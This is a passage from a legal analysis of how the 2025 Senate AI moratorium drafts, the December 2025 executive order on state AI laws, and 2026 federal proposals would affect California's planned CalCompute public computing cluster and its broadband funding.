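The second draft tied the ban to the money more closely. It renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause". Axios (2025) reported on June 23 that the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, had approved the provision. The committee published the text on June 25, and *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), an article from the Center for American Progress, quotes its main clauses. The ten-year pause now applied only to states "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated" after the bill became law.

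The June 25 draft also added a requirement that projects with BEAD money use master services agreements negotiated by NTIA or find terms at least as good. These standing contracts would give buyers bulk discounts on AI infrastructure. NTIA would spend $25 million of the $500 million on negotiating them.

A third draft followed on June 27 and narrowed the funding terms, according to the Center for American Progress. Cruz then negotiated a fourth draft with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium. Their June 29 text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, cut the pause to five years. It also listed types of general state law that could survive, including laws on child online safety and on the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Its funding clause was narrower than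 the June 25 version. "No funds made available under subsection (b)(5)(A) may be obligated" to a noncompliant state, and that subsection contains only the new $500 million.

### $500 million or $42.45 billion

The senators argued for most of that week about how much money a state would lose by continuing to regulate AI. Cruz's side maintained the pause was voluntary. The Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, states that the conditions apply "if - and only if" a state chooses to take some of the new $500 million. Cruz's office said the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025).

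Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. She pointed out that the June 25 draft withheld amounts available under "this section", which was the entire BEAD statute. States had not yet committed their grants to the companies that would build the networks, so the draft could freeze that money too. She gave the example of Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. Utah would have had to certify that it was observing the pause even if it wanted none of the new money.

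Weiner reported Cruz's supporters' reasonable answer that the pause covered only money NTIA obligated after the bill became law, and that NTIA had already obligated the original $42.45 billion. But Weiner added that if the drafters had meant only the new money, they could easily have referred to the subsection that provided it.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary from the legal research group LawAI, took a position between the two sides. They accepted that subsection (p) affected only new money, but a separate clause let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds", with no limit on which grants, from a state that broke the pause. A state that accepted a share of the $500 million and then violated the pause, even by accident, could lose its whole broadband allocation. A state that refused the new money might also face the pause if the department took back its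 old grant for another reason, such as wasteful spending, and then awarded it again.

The critics read the June 25 draft more accurately, at least on the power to take back grants. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also weakened Cruz's case by posting that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI", which is hard to reconcile with a program that states were free to ignore.

By June 27 the drafters had made roughly the change that Weiner thought would have been simple. The Center for American Progress cites a Bloomberg report that the parliamentarian had asked for a rewrite. The new text let NTIA take back a state's grants for violating the pause only "if obligated any funds made available under subsection (b)(5)(A)". Bullock's *The AI moratorium* (2025) concluded that states could now clearly opt out, and named California and New York as wealthy states that might. But a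 state that took any of the new money would still put all its BEAD funding at risk. Cruz's office did not dispute this. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025), it maintained that only states taking the extra money could lose their existing grants.

Cantwell continued to object after the June 29 compromise. In a Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, she warned that Lutnick could use the BEAD formula to make states take the new money. The statute gives this warning little support, because the formula divides only the original appropriation and the June 29 text provided no formula for the $500 million. She also warned that Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state accepted the money. This warning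 is stronger, because NTIA did have to approve those plans, and Weiner noted that its BEAD decisions are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency in court.

The compromise lasted about a day before Blackburn withdrew her support, saying that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as MeriTalk reported. She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to strike section 40012, which contained both the pause and the $500 million. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on July 1. Cruz voted for it, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it. President Trump signed H.R. 1 without the pause or the money on July 4, according to Inside Privacy. His December 2025 executive order later attached its own condition to BEAD money.

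### Could the fund have paid for CalCompute?

The Senate drafts would have let states also use BEAD grants for "the construction and deployment of infrastructure for the provision of artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. None of the senators mentioned public computing clusters in their published arguments, so whether one would qualify depends on how the text is read.

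CalCompute fits this list of uses better than it fits the exception for state laws that help AI to be deployed, because the list refers to deploying infrastructure, and a finished cluster is deployed infrastructure. The exception refers to deploying AI, so one could object that a research cluster is mainly for developing models.

It is unclear what counts as "provision". A cluster that serves finished models to users clearly helps provide them. A cluster that researchers use to train models for their own experiments may not provide models to anyone else, although training is a necessary step in producing a model that someone could provide. H.R. 1's broad definition of an AI system would help California here because it includes hardware. If the cluster were itself an AI system, giving people access to it would be the provision of an AI system. Under the House exception, however, the same argument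 could have made the specification for CalCompute a forbidden design requirement.

The University of California could not have applied to NTIA directly. Only states are eligible entities, though local governments can apply if a state's application fails. A state that receives a grant must "competitively award subgrants" to the organizations that carry out the work. The BEAD statute defines a subgrantee as an entity that receives grant money from the state for a permitted use, which does not exclude a public university. Because it has its own governing board, the university would have a better claim than a state agency to be an entity separate from the state.

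The competition might have been awkward, because SB 53 requires reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California, while the BEAD statute requires a state to distribute funds in an "equitable and non-discriminatory manner". California could probably have invited bids to run a publicly owned cluster with access for academics, which would suit a university, but choosing the university before holding the competition would have been risky. The university would also have had to show that it had the money, managers and technical ability to run the cluster.

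BEAD's matching requirement would probably not have applied to the AI infrastructure money. States or their subgrantees must normally contribute at least 25 percent of a project's cost from nonfederal sources, but that rule covers broadband networks, and the Senate drafts did not extend it to AI infrastructure.

The fund was for construction, but the CalCompute section provides only for a report. BEAD already allowed grants for "data collection, broadband mapping, and planning", but the rest of that list concerns internet access, so a study of a computing cluster fits it poorly. A federal award also would not have been enough to bring the CalCompute section into operation, because subdivision (k) requires an appropriation by the state. California would have needed a further law to build anything, whether with federal money or its own.

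### Would CalCompute have broken the pause?

A state that took the money could keep a plan for a public cluster only if the plan complied with the pause. The Senate drafts used the House's wording to describe the banned laws, so the CalCompute section was probably outside the pause for the same reasons as under the House version.

If NTIA or a court disagreed, the exception for laws that help AI would matter, and by the end of June it had become much more favorable to CalCompute. The June 5 draft kept the House's three conditions and joined them with "and", so a law had to meet all three. The June 29 text put "or" between the first two, so a law could qualify if its primary purpose and effect was to help AI or if it put no substantive requirement on AI. The condition on fees still applied either way.

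The "or" would have removed the hardest problems that the House exception posed for California. The state would have needed to show only that the CalCompute section imposes no requirements on AI models or systems, not that an unbuilt cluster already had an effect or that "deployment" includes training a model. If a challenger replied that the cluster was an AI system and "fully owned" was a design requirement, California could still have relied on the section's purpose, but it would then have had to show the effect as well.

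Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, another LawAI commentary, described the restructuring as a slight adjustment, probably meant to make clear that the fee condition applied throughout. They also noted that the part about streamlining official procedures now covered procedures "related to the adoption or deployment" of AI. This wording was slightly broader than the old one but did not help CalCompute, which streamlines no procedure. The restructuring may well have been minor for the laws they were discussing, but for CalCompute it was the biggest difference between the House and Senate exceptions.

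The Senate also dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws, a change the Center for American Progress criticized in *4 Reasons the Senate's AI Pause Should Be Opposed* (2025). The change incidentally helps CalCompute, because the exemption's wording had been the best evidence that SB 53 should be judged as a whole, and the June 5 and June 29 texts contain nothing like it.

The June 29 text's new proviso about burdens would not have affected the CalCompute section. It allowed a generally applicable law to put requirements on AI only if the law did so "without undue or disproportionate burden". Arnold and Bullock thought this would defeat laws that Blackburn wanted to save, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists and mostly affects AI companies. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* rejected that reading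 and predicted that states would instead stretch the exemption for general laws. Either way, the proviso limits a defense that only laws imposing requirements need. Even if the ownership rule counted as a requirement, the defense would not apply, because a plan for one state cluster is not a generally applicable law.

### The price of the money

California's other laws would have caused it trouble. Under the House ban, a court could have suspended SB 53's safety duties and left CalCompute alone. Under the Senate offer, NTIA would have assessed whether the state was complying with the pause. California could have failed that test by continuing to enforce a single AI regulation, even if the proposed cluster was entirely acceptable.

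Passing CalCompute as a separate bill would therefore not have helped. SB 53's publication and reporting rules were a week away when the Senate voted, but Cantwell's list of laws at risk included two other California statutes. One required developers to publish information about their training data, and the other required companies to help people identify AI-generated content. To receive money for a cluster, California would have had to stop enforcing both, and later SB 53's safety duties too. New York would have faced the same choice with Empire AI, its public cluster, even though a separate law had established it.

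A state that accepted the money could also have faced lawsuits. Bullock and Arnold thought that private companies could probably sue to stop a participating state from enforcing its AI laws, because courts had allowed such suits under a similarly worded airline law. If they were right, a court might have held California to the pause even if the state was willing to lose its grant.

California would have given up a lot for a fairly small sum. No draft specified how NTIA should divide the $500 million. As an illustration, if NTIA had used the same proportions as for the original BEAD money, when it allocated California about $1.86 billion of $42.45 billion (4.4 percent), the state would have received about $22 million, or $21 million after subtracting the $25 million for negotiating contracts. New York's state government and state university committed $275 million to Empire AI. California's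 share would have covered about 8 percent of a project that size, and the full $500 million would not have covered two.

The estimate is rough, because if many states had declined the offer, those that accepted might have received more. SB 53 sets no size for CalCompute, and $21 million could have bought a useful cluster for a few research groups. But by accepting, California would have risked having its whole $1.86 billion broadband grant taken back, almost $90 for every dollar gained. Declining would have been the sensible choice for a state with as many AI laws as California.

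A state that declined the $500 million might still have been able to spend federal money on a cluster. The drafts made AI infrastructure a permitted use of *all* BEAD grants, including any money left over from broadband projects, as Weiner pointed out. Under the June 29 text, the pause applied only to states that took money from the new fund. Read literally, that text would have let California refuse the new money, continue to enforce its AI laws and spend part of its existing grant on a cluster.

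Critics of the bill saw the wider list of uses as a threat to rural internet service. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, sought to require that BEAD money connect every home, business, library and school before any of it went to AI infrastructure, according to Communications Daily (2025). California would also have needed NTIA's approval for its spending plan. Lutnick's department had promised a single national standard, so it would have had little reason to approve a computing cluster for a state that was keeping its own AI rules.

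## The December 2025 executive order and its carve-out for computing infrastructure

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025, after Congress had twice failed to preempt them. An executive order can direct federal officials to use powers they already have, but it can't cancel a state law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress provides the authority, and Congress had just declined to provide it. As the law firm ZwillGen noted in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts.

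The order therefore pursues preemption indirectly. Section 8(a) of the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directs two presidential advisers to recommend a federal law that would preempt state AI laws in conflict with the order's policy. One is the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and the other is the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. Section 8(b) limits what they may recommend. Their recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws relating to" any of these subjects:

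- child safety;
- "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms" (the *compute carve-out*);
- "State government procurement and use of AI" (the *state-use carve-out*);
- any topics that somebody adds later.

### An instruction to two advisers

Section 8(b) restricts what two advisers could put in a recommendation to Congress, which Congress was free to ignore. It neither displaces nor protects any state law. California could not sue if the advisers disregarded the restriction because, under section 9(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States.

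The advisers could have obeyed section 8(b) without helping CalCompute. If they had recommended a ban on state AI regulation that left out computing infrastructure, they would not have proposed preempting an infrastructure law, but Congress might still have drafted the ban broadly enough to cover one. A promise not to recommend preemption is weaker than a statutory exception, which a state can cite in court. The advisers' recommendation followed in March 2026.

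CalCompute may not have needed the carve-out, since section 8(a) calls for preempting only state laws that conflict with the order's policy. Section 2 defines that policy as strengthening American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". The CalCompute section burdens no company, and a plan to give researchers and startups more computing power is easy to present as support for American AI. Although a state plan is not a *national* framework, the order criticizes state regulation and contains no objection to states spending their own money on AI.

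The carve-outs were a late addition. A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 called for a legislative recommendation but did not exclude any subjects from it. The draft also criticized SB 53, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), while the final order names only Colorado's AI Act. Removing the reference to SB 53 made little legal difference, because other parts of the final order still target similar disclosure laws.

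Some published summaries treat the carve-outs as exemptions from the whole order. Hayes, Schenck and colleagues wrote in *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, that state laws on children and on government use of AI "will not be invalidated". This is misleading because the order doesn't invalidate any state law. ZwillGen was more careful about the order's legal force but still described child safety as carved out of "federal preemption efforts", a phrase that would naturally include lawsuits and funding conditions, although the carve-outs in section 8(b) don't apply to either.

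The mistake is easy to make if one assumes the order itself preempts state law. Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, described it as "blocking the enactment and enforcement" of state AI rules, and an order that did that would need exceptions. The White House added to the confusion by informally saying it wouldn't target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story. That assurance is broader than section 8(b) in that it isn't confined to a recommendation, but it doesn't mention computing infrastructure.

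### Does "AI compute" include a public cluster?

The compute carve-out is still evidence of what the administration was willing to leave to the states, and its wording suits CalCompute much better than the House's exception did. A law need only *relate to* the listed subject, regardless of its purpose, its effect or whether it puts requirements on AI.

Courts usually read "relating to" broadly. Here the phrase describes the laws that the advisers must leave alone, so a broad reading protects more state laws, whereas in a ban it would displace more. A law can relate to computing infrastructure before anyone has built it, so it doesn't matter here that CalCompute has had no effect yet, which was its hardest problem under the House text. The distinction between developing and deploying AI doesn't matter either, since both take computing power.

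The carve-outs cover only "otherwise lawful" state laws, which excludes any that are invalid for some other reason, such as a conflict with the Constitution. Nothing in the text of the CalCompute section makes it unlawful. But the order doesn't specify who decides whether a law is lawful, and advisers who wanted to recommend preempting an infrastructure law could first assert that it was already unconstitutional.

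The main uncertainty is what "AI compute and data center infrastructure" covers. "Compute" is the industry's word for computing power. Read narrowly, the phrase refers to laws about private data centers, such as rules on where companies may build them and how they get electricity and water. Read broadly, it covers any state law about computing capacity, including a law that plans a state-owned cluster.

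The best argument for the narrow reading is the exclusion of "permitting reforms". People don't usually exclude something from a category unless it would otherwise belong there, so the drafters must have been thinking about construction. The term "preemption" also fits a rule that binds companies more naturally than a state's plan to buy computers.

The text still supports the broad reading better. The exclusion shows that the category includes laws about building data centers, but not that it is limited to them. The carve-out doesn't refer to private ownership or regulation. If the drafters had meant only the siting and supply of data centers, "data center infrastructure" would have been enough, and "AI compute" would add almost nothing. The next item on the list, state procurement and use of AI, also shows that they were willing to protect what states do for themselves.

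A public cluster could fall under both the compute carve-out and the separate item for the states' own activities. The existence of that separate item is therefore weak evidence that the compute carve-out concerns only private facilities. Even if the two items overlap, each still covers things the other does not, such as a state's purchase of a chatbot or a private company's data center.

"Relating to" must have a limit, though. It would be too broad a reading to say that SB 53's safety duties relate to "AI compute" because the law identifies frontier developers partly by how much computing they use to train a model. The word "infrastructure" most naturally applies to both halves of the phrase, and the safety duties have nothing to do with who builds or owns the machines. The amount of computing only determines which developers the duties cover.

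Treating SB 53 as a single law would raise the same problem here. That approach would have hurt CalCompute under the House exception, but under the order it could help the safety duties, because an act containing a plan for a public cluster does, in a sense, relate to computing infrastructure. An administration whose draft order had criticized SB 53 would be unlikely to accept that one section on computing protected the rest of the act. Applying the carve-out section by section makes more sense, so that it covers CalCompute but not the safety duties.

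The exclusion for "generally applicable permitting reforms" is awkwardly worded. Read literally, it lets the advisers propose preempting state permitting reforms, which is odd because states usually reform permitting to make building easier. The drafters more likely wanted to allow a federal reform that would override slow state procedures for data centers and other construction.

CalCompute is outside the exclusion on either interpretation, because Section 11546.8 neither grants permits nor changes how anyone obtains them, and a plan for one cluster is not generally applicable. If California eventually built a facility for the cluster, a federal permitting law might change how the state or the university got approval for the building, as it would for a warehouse or a hospital. That law would not affect the plan for the cluster.

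### Whose use of AI?

The state-use carve-out is a less certain fit for CalCompute. It covers the procurement and use of AI, and CalCompute would require buying a lot of equipment. But buying chips and networking gear counts as procuring AI only if "AI" includes the hardware that runs it. H.R. 1's definition of an AI system included hardware, but the order doesn't define the term.

The word "use" raises a different difficulty, because most of the cluster's users would be researchers, along with some startups. A state agency running its own models there would be making government use of AI, but a private company or a Stanford scholar would not, even on a state-owned machine.

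Researchers at the University of California fall somewhere in between, because the university is a public institution but people don't normally call a professor's experiment "state government" use. California could argue that the state uses AI whenever it runs a cluster as a public service, much as a city uses buses even though passengers ride in them. The comparison fits the equipment better than the research done on it.

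The state-use carve-out would probably protect California's purchasing decisions and any work that agencies did on the cluster. It would give less protection to terms of use for private researchers, so the state would have to rely on the compute carve-out for those. If the advisers had doubts about public clusters, they could have added such clusters under the fourth item, which leaves the list open, but no state could have required them to.

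### Lawsuits by the Justice Department

Other parts of the order took effect without action by Congress, and none contains the carve-outs. Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy. The Attorney General created it on January 9, 2026, in a memo to all Justice Department employees, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

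The order suggests suing on the grounds that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or is preempted by existing federal regulations. The task force may also sue over any law that the Attorney General considers unlawful for another reason. LawAI described this last ground as any legal basis that the department "can come up with". The broad list of grounds doesn't make a state law any easier to defeat, because a judge would still have to agree that the law was invalid.

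The department would have a weak case against the CalCompute section alone. The section governs nobody's conduct in other states, and in California it governs only the officials and consortium members who would carry it out. For the second ground, the department would have to find an existing federal regulation that conflicts with a state's plan to study and design a cluster, and the order mentions none. The section is also inoperative until California funds it, so a court might well decide that there is nothing to dispute yet.

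If the department sued anyway, California couldn't use the compute carve-out as a defense. The state could still quote it to show that the administration itself had treated computing infrastructure as a proper subject for state law, which might embarrass the government's lawyers.

SB 53's safety duties are a more likely target because they bind companies that offer their models across the country. The law firm Baker Botts expected the Commerce Department to identify laws first and then refer them to the task force. But section 3 doesn't require the task force to wait. The section covers laws on the Commerce Department's list "if appropriate", and any others that conflict with the order's policy.

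In its first known move, the department joined a lawsuit on April 24, 2026, that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had filed to challenge the Colorado AI Act. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, the department argued that the act violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it both compels AI developers to discriminate and lets them discriminate to promote diversity. When Axios published *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the department had not answered a question about whether the case was part of the work the order required.

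In June the Associated Press reported that the White House had not indicated that it had enforced the order by going to court against a state's AI law. That report is hard to reconcile with the Colorado case, unless it refers only to suits the federal government began itself. Neither report mentions a suit against SB 53, and no such suit is publicly known.

The Colorado claim suggests a small legal risk for CalCompute. Equal protection applies to what a state provides as well as to what it regulates, so public ownership would not shield CalCompute from a similar claim. The CalCompute section calls for AI that is "equitable", and the administration is suspicious of such language. In a post on the Colorado case, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, objected to requiring AI models to alter truthful output "to comply with DEI". But the CalCompute section doesn't set requirements for model output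 or sort users by race or sex. A similar claim would become plausible only if the eventual terms of use did one of those things. Such terms would also have trouble qualifying as "otherwise lawful".

### The list of onerous laws

Section 4 directed the Secretary of Commerce to publish an evaluation of state AI laws within 90 days, by March 11, 2026. The evaluation had to identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy and laws that the task force should challenge. At a minimum, it had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may "compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in a way that violates the Constitution, for example by infringing their freedom of speech.

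The second type is the main danger for SB 53 because the law imposes publication and reporting rules. Only a court can decide whether any of these rules violates the First Amendment, but the Commerce Department could list SB 53 without a ruling. ZwillGen predicted that transparency requirements would be among the likely targets.

The report that the CalCompute section requires would come from a state agency, and developers would not have to disclose anything for it. The consortium might ask companies about their cloud platforms when it surveys existing resources, but the section gives it no power to make them answer.

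The evaluation could even have listed CalCompute as a good example, since section 4 lets the Secretary identify state laws that promote AI innovation. That listing would have had little practical value. Pillsbury, another law firm, wrote that the Secretary would be responsible for setting funding conditions "or granting additional funds" based on the evaluation, but the order's funding section only penalizes states whose laws are listed as onerous. Praise for CalCompute also would not have canceled a finding that the safety duties were onerous.

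There is no reliable sign that the department had published the list or formally named SB 53 by December 2026. In late April, Axios reported the evaluation's March 11 deadline but didn't describe any result. In September, federal officials still had not announced which states would lose broadband money over their AI laws, an announcement that depends on the list.

California could end up on the list even if the department did not include SB 53. The state has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

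### Broadband money and other grants

The funding condition in section 5(a) could cost California money over the safety duties without affecting CalCompute. It applies to BEAD, the broadband program to which the Senate had tried to attach its pause on state AI enforcement. About $21 billion of the program's $42.45 billion remained after the Trump administration changed its rules to favor cheaper projects. The order directed NTIA, which runs the program, to issue a notice on who could receive the rest. As far as federal law allowed, states with AI laws on the Commerce Department's list were to be ineligible for "non-deployment funds", meaning money for purposes other than building networks.

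This condition is worse for California than the Senate's, which would have asked states to stop *enforcing* their AI regulations. Section 5(a) excludes states "with" onerous laws, so a state might have to repeal a law to become eligible, though NTIA could choose a milder rule. Because the exclusion applies to the whole state, California could lose the entire amount even if the Commerce Department objected to only one chapter of SB 53, and repealing the CalCompute section would not recover it.

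The words "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" allow for possible limits on NTIA's power. BEAD exists to extend internet service, and courts expect grant conditions to have some connection to the grant's purpose. This is probably why the order also required the notice to describe how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens broadband networks and the AI applications that rely on them. That argument would be especially weak against CalCompute, because CalCompute would give people another reason to want a fast connection.

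NTIA missed the March 11 deadline for these rules, and its head, Arielle Roth, wanted more time to review comments and hear from state officials, as Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported. The agency held listening sessions in the spring on uses such as digital literacy and cheaper devices. In June, Roth told a House subcommittee that guidance on non-deployment funds would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026).

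NTIA's September 3 notice instead opened another round of network building for places that earlier rounds had missed. Guidance on other uses was still to come and must also specify the states barred because of their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). The next day, a spokesperson said the September notice was the guidance Roth had promised and the rest would follow once NTIA had a better idea of the new round's cost, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

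The September notice allowed up to 97 days to settle which locations were eligible, 90 days for bidding and another 90 for NTIA's approval, or about nine months in all. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported at the end of September that states were still waiting. *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (Neenan, 2026) reported on November 12 that states had received their lists of tentatively eligible locations and would have about three months to handle challenges. On that schedule, NTIA might not approve the last projects until the summer of 2027.

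The new round also reduces the money that the AI condition covers. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that reaching the additional locations could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. If that is right, $11.7 billion to $15.4 billion would be left for other purposes. NTIA's tentative count of locations was less than half of Santorelli's upper figure, so the remainder could be larger.

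California's share is uncertain but probably substantial. In November 2026 the state accepted $1.4 billion to build networks (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). NTIA had allocated it about $1.86 billion. The difference, around $460 million, is a rough ceiling on what California could lose under section 5(a), because the new building round and administrative costs would use some of it. The $1.4 billion is deployment money, which section 5(a) doesn't require NTIA to withhold.

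California accepted that money while disputing its terms. The California Public Utilities Commission sent the Commerce Department a letter saying the grant's terms were vague and didn't override state law, but federal officials gave it little weight, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). The dispute was over telecommunications rules, including the state's net neutrality law, and accounts of it don't mention AI. California couldn't easily do the same with the AI condition, because a state that is ineligible for a grant has no terms to accept and contest. It would have to challenge the exclusion itself.

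Losing the non-deployment money would not directly affect CalCompute, which would not have received it under the current rules. The Senate's plan to let states spend BEAD grants on AI infrastructure failed along with the pause, and the uses discussed at NTIA's listening sessions were unrelated to computing clusters. The loss could still hurt CalCompute indirectly, because California might have to replace some of the money from its own budget, which is also the most obvious source of funds for a public cluster.

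Section 5(b) could matter more to a working CalCompute. It directs federal agencies to assess their discretionary grants and decide whether they may attach conditions about state AI laws. Agencies could ask a state that already has a conflicting law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce that law while the grant lasts. The CalCompute section would probably not conflict with the order's policy, and an agreement not to enforce it would mean very little.

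But if California applied for a federal research grant to help pay for the cluster, the agency might demand that the state stop enforcing SB 53's safety duties in return. The project would then depend on giving up rules in a different part of the same act, even though no federal official objected to the project itself. If the University of California applied instead, it could argue that it doesn't enforce SB 53 and can't sign such an agreement for the state. The order doesn't address this situation. As of June 2026, the Associated Press had found no indication that the administration had withheld money from any state under the order.

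### Federal rules on disclosure and deception

The order's last two tasks concern what developers disclose and what their models produce. Section 6 directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The chairman has 90 days to do so, starting when the Commerce Department publishes its list.

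An FCC standard could preempt state law, which the order itself cannot do, but only if Congress has given the commission authority over AI models, and that is seriously doubtful. SB 53's publication and reporting rules would be the most likely targets. The CalCompute section contains no disclosure rule for AI models, so a standard limited to disclosure would not affect it.

Section 7 gave the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until March 11, 2026 to issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI models. The statement was to explain when that ban preempts state laws requiring models to alter truthful outputs. A policy statement gives an agency's interpretation of the law, which courts don't have to accept. Even an aggressive interpretation would have little bearing on SB 53's safety duties, which don't dictate what models produce.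 It wouldn't affect the CalCompute section unless California required researchers to alter their models' truthful outputs to use the cluster.

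## The White House recommendation and the congressional drafts of 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the recommendation that the executive order had called for, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It is a seven-part list of proposals to Congress, on subjects from child safety to copyright, and contains no statutory wording. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an explainer from a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the list is not binding and gives no orders to federal agencies. The framework matters to CalCompute mainly as evidence of how much of the order's compute carve-out the administration wanted Congress to adopt.

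The White House recommendation and the main House draft that followed keep very little of the carve-out. The recommendation would protect state zoning laws but doesn't mention computing power, and the House draft has no exception for computing. CalCompute is still probably safer under these texts than under H.R. 1, because they would preempt less state law.

### What the White House asked Congress to preempt

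The White House recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens." It says states should not regulate AI development, which it considers inherently interstate and important to foreign policy and national security. It also says states should not unduly burden people's use of AI for activities that would be legal without it, or penalize developers when somebody else uses their models to break the law.

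The CalCompute section does none of these things. Its stated purpose includes advancing the development of AI, the subject the White House most wants to keep states from regulating, but the section helps researchers develop models and doesn't regulate how they do it.

The recommendation also says, more vaguely, that state laws should not "govern areas better suited to the Federal Government" or work against the national strategy for AI dominance. It would be a stretch to object to CalCompute on the ground that large-scale AI computing is one of those areas. A state that buys computers for its researchers doesn't govern anyone else's computing, and more American computing power would serve the strategy.

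CalCompute therefore probably wouldn't need an exception. The exceptions still matter, because Congress could write a broader ban than the White House requested. Each item in section 8(b) of the order has a rough counterpart in the recommendation:

| Section 8(b) of the order | March 2026 recommendation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | General state laws that protect children | No express protection for child safety laws written specifically for AI |
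| AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than general permitting reforms | State zoning laws on where AI infrastructure goes | Narrower, and "compute" is gone |
| State government procurement and use of AI | Requirements on a state's own use of AI, through procurement or the services it provides | Broader, because it adds services |
| Topics to be added later | General state laws applied to AI developers and users, such as those against fraud | Fills in the open item |

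### Zoning instead of computing

The order protected laws *relating to* computing infrastructure, but the recommendation protects only states' authority over "the placement of AI infrastructure". The CalCompute section deals with placement in one sense, since it calls for reasonable efforts to place the cluster within the University of California. But that is a choice of institution, not a rule about what people may build on a piece of land, as in zoning laws.

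The narrower wording probably reflects a dispute over private data centers. The law firm commentary *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) observed that many states were considering limits on where companies could build data centers, and that the White House chose not to override state and local zoning decisions. The recommendation's other data center proposals would speed up federal permits, help developers generate their own power and keep household electricity bills from rising. They would not affect a public cluster's purpose or ownership.

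The advisers arguably stayed within their instructions, because they did not propose preempting infrastructure laws as such. But a state rule on data centers' water use, for example, is not a zoning law, so the recommendation's exceptions would not protect it if Congress decided that it was an unduly burdensome AI law. Section 8(b), by contrast, told the advisers to leave such laws alone.

The exception for a state's own use of AI became more helpful to CalCompute, because it now covers "services they provide like law enforcement and public education". California could argue that a university computing service for students and faculty is part of public education, so professors' research would fit better than under the order. The exception also protects requirements on a state's own use, and the CalCompute section consists almost entirely of requirements on state bodies. Startups' use of CalCompute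 remains harder to fit under the exception, because renting computers to a private company is not public education and not obviously the state's own use of AI.

The recommendation does not propose any publicly funded computing. The closest proposals are grants and tax incentives to help small businesses adopt AI tools, and federal datasets that companies and academics could use to train models. The recommendation would also support technical assistance and demonstration projects at land-grant institutions, including the University of California. These proposals would neither pay for a state cluster nor protect one from preemption. They suggest that the administration accepts public help for AI development, and academics who receive free training data would still need computers to train on it.

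### Regulating development or targeting it

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more members of each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI said the draft took months to negotiate, while Obernolte looked for a Democrat willing to support preemption. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated her to support it.

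Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is the bill's preemption clause. Under it, no state or locality could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The clause would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

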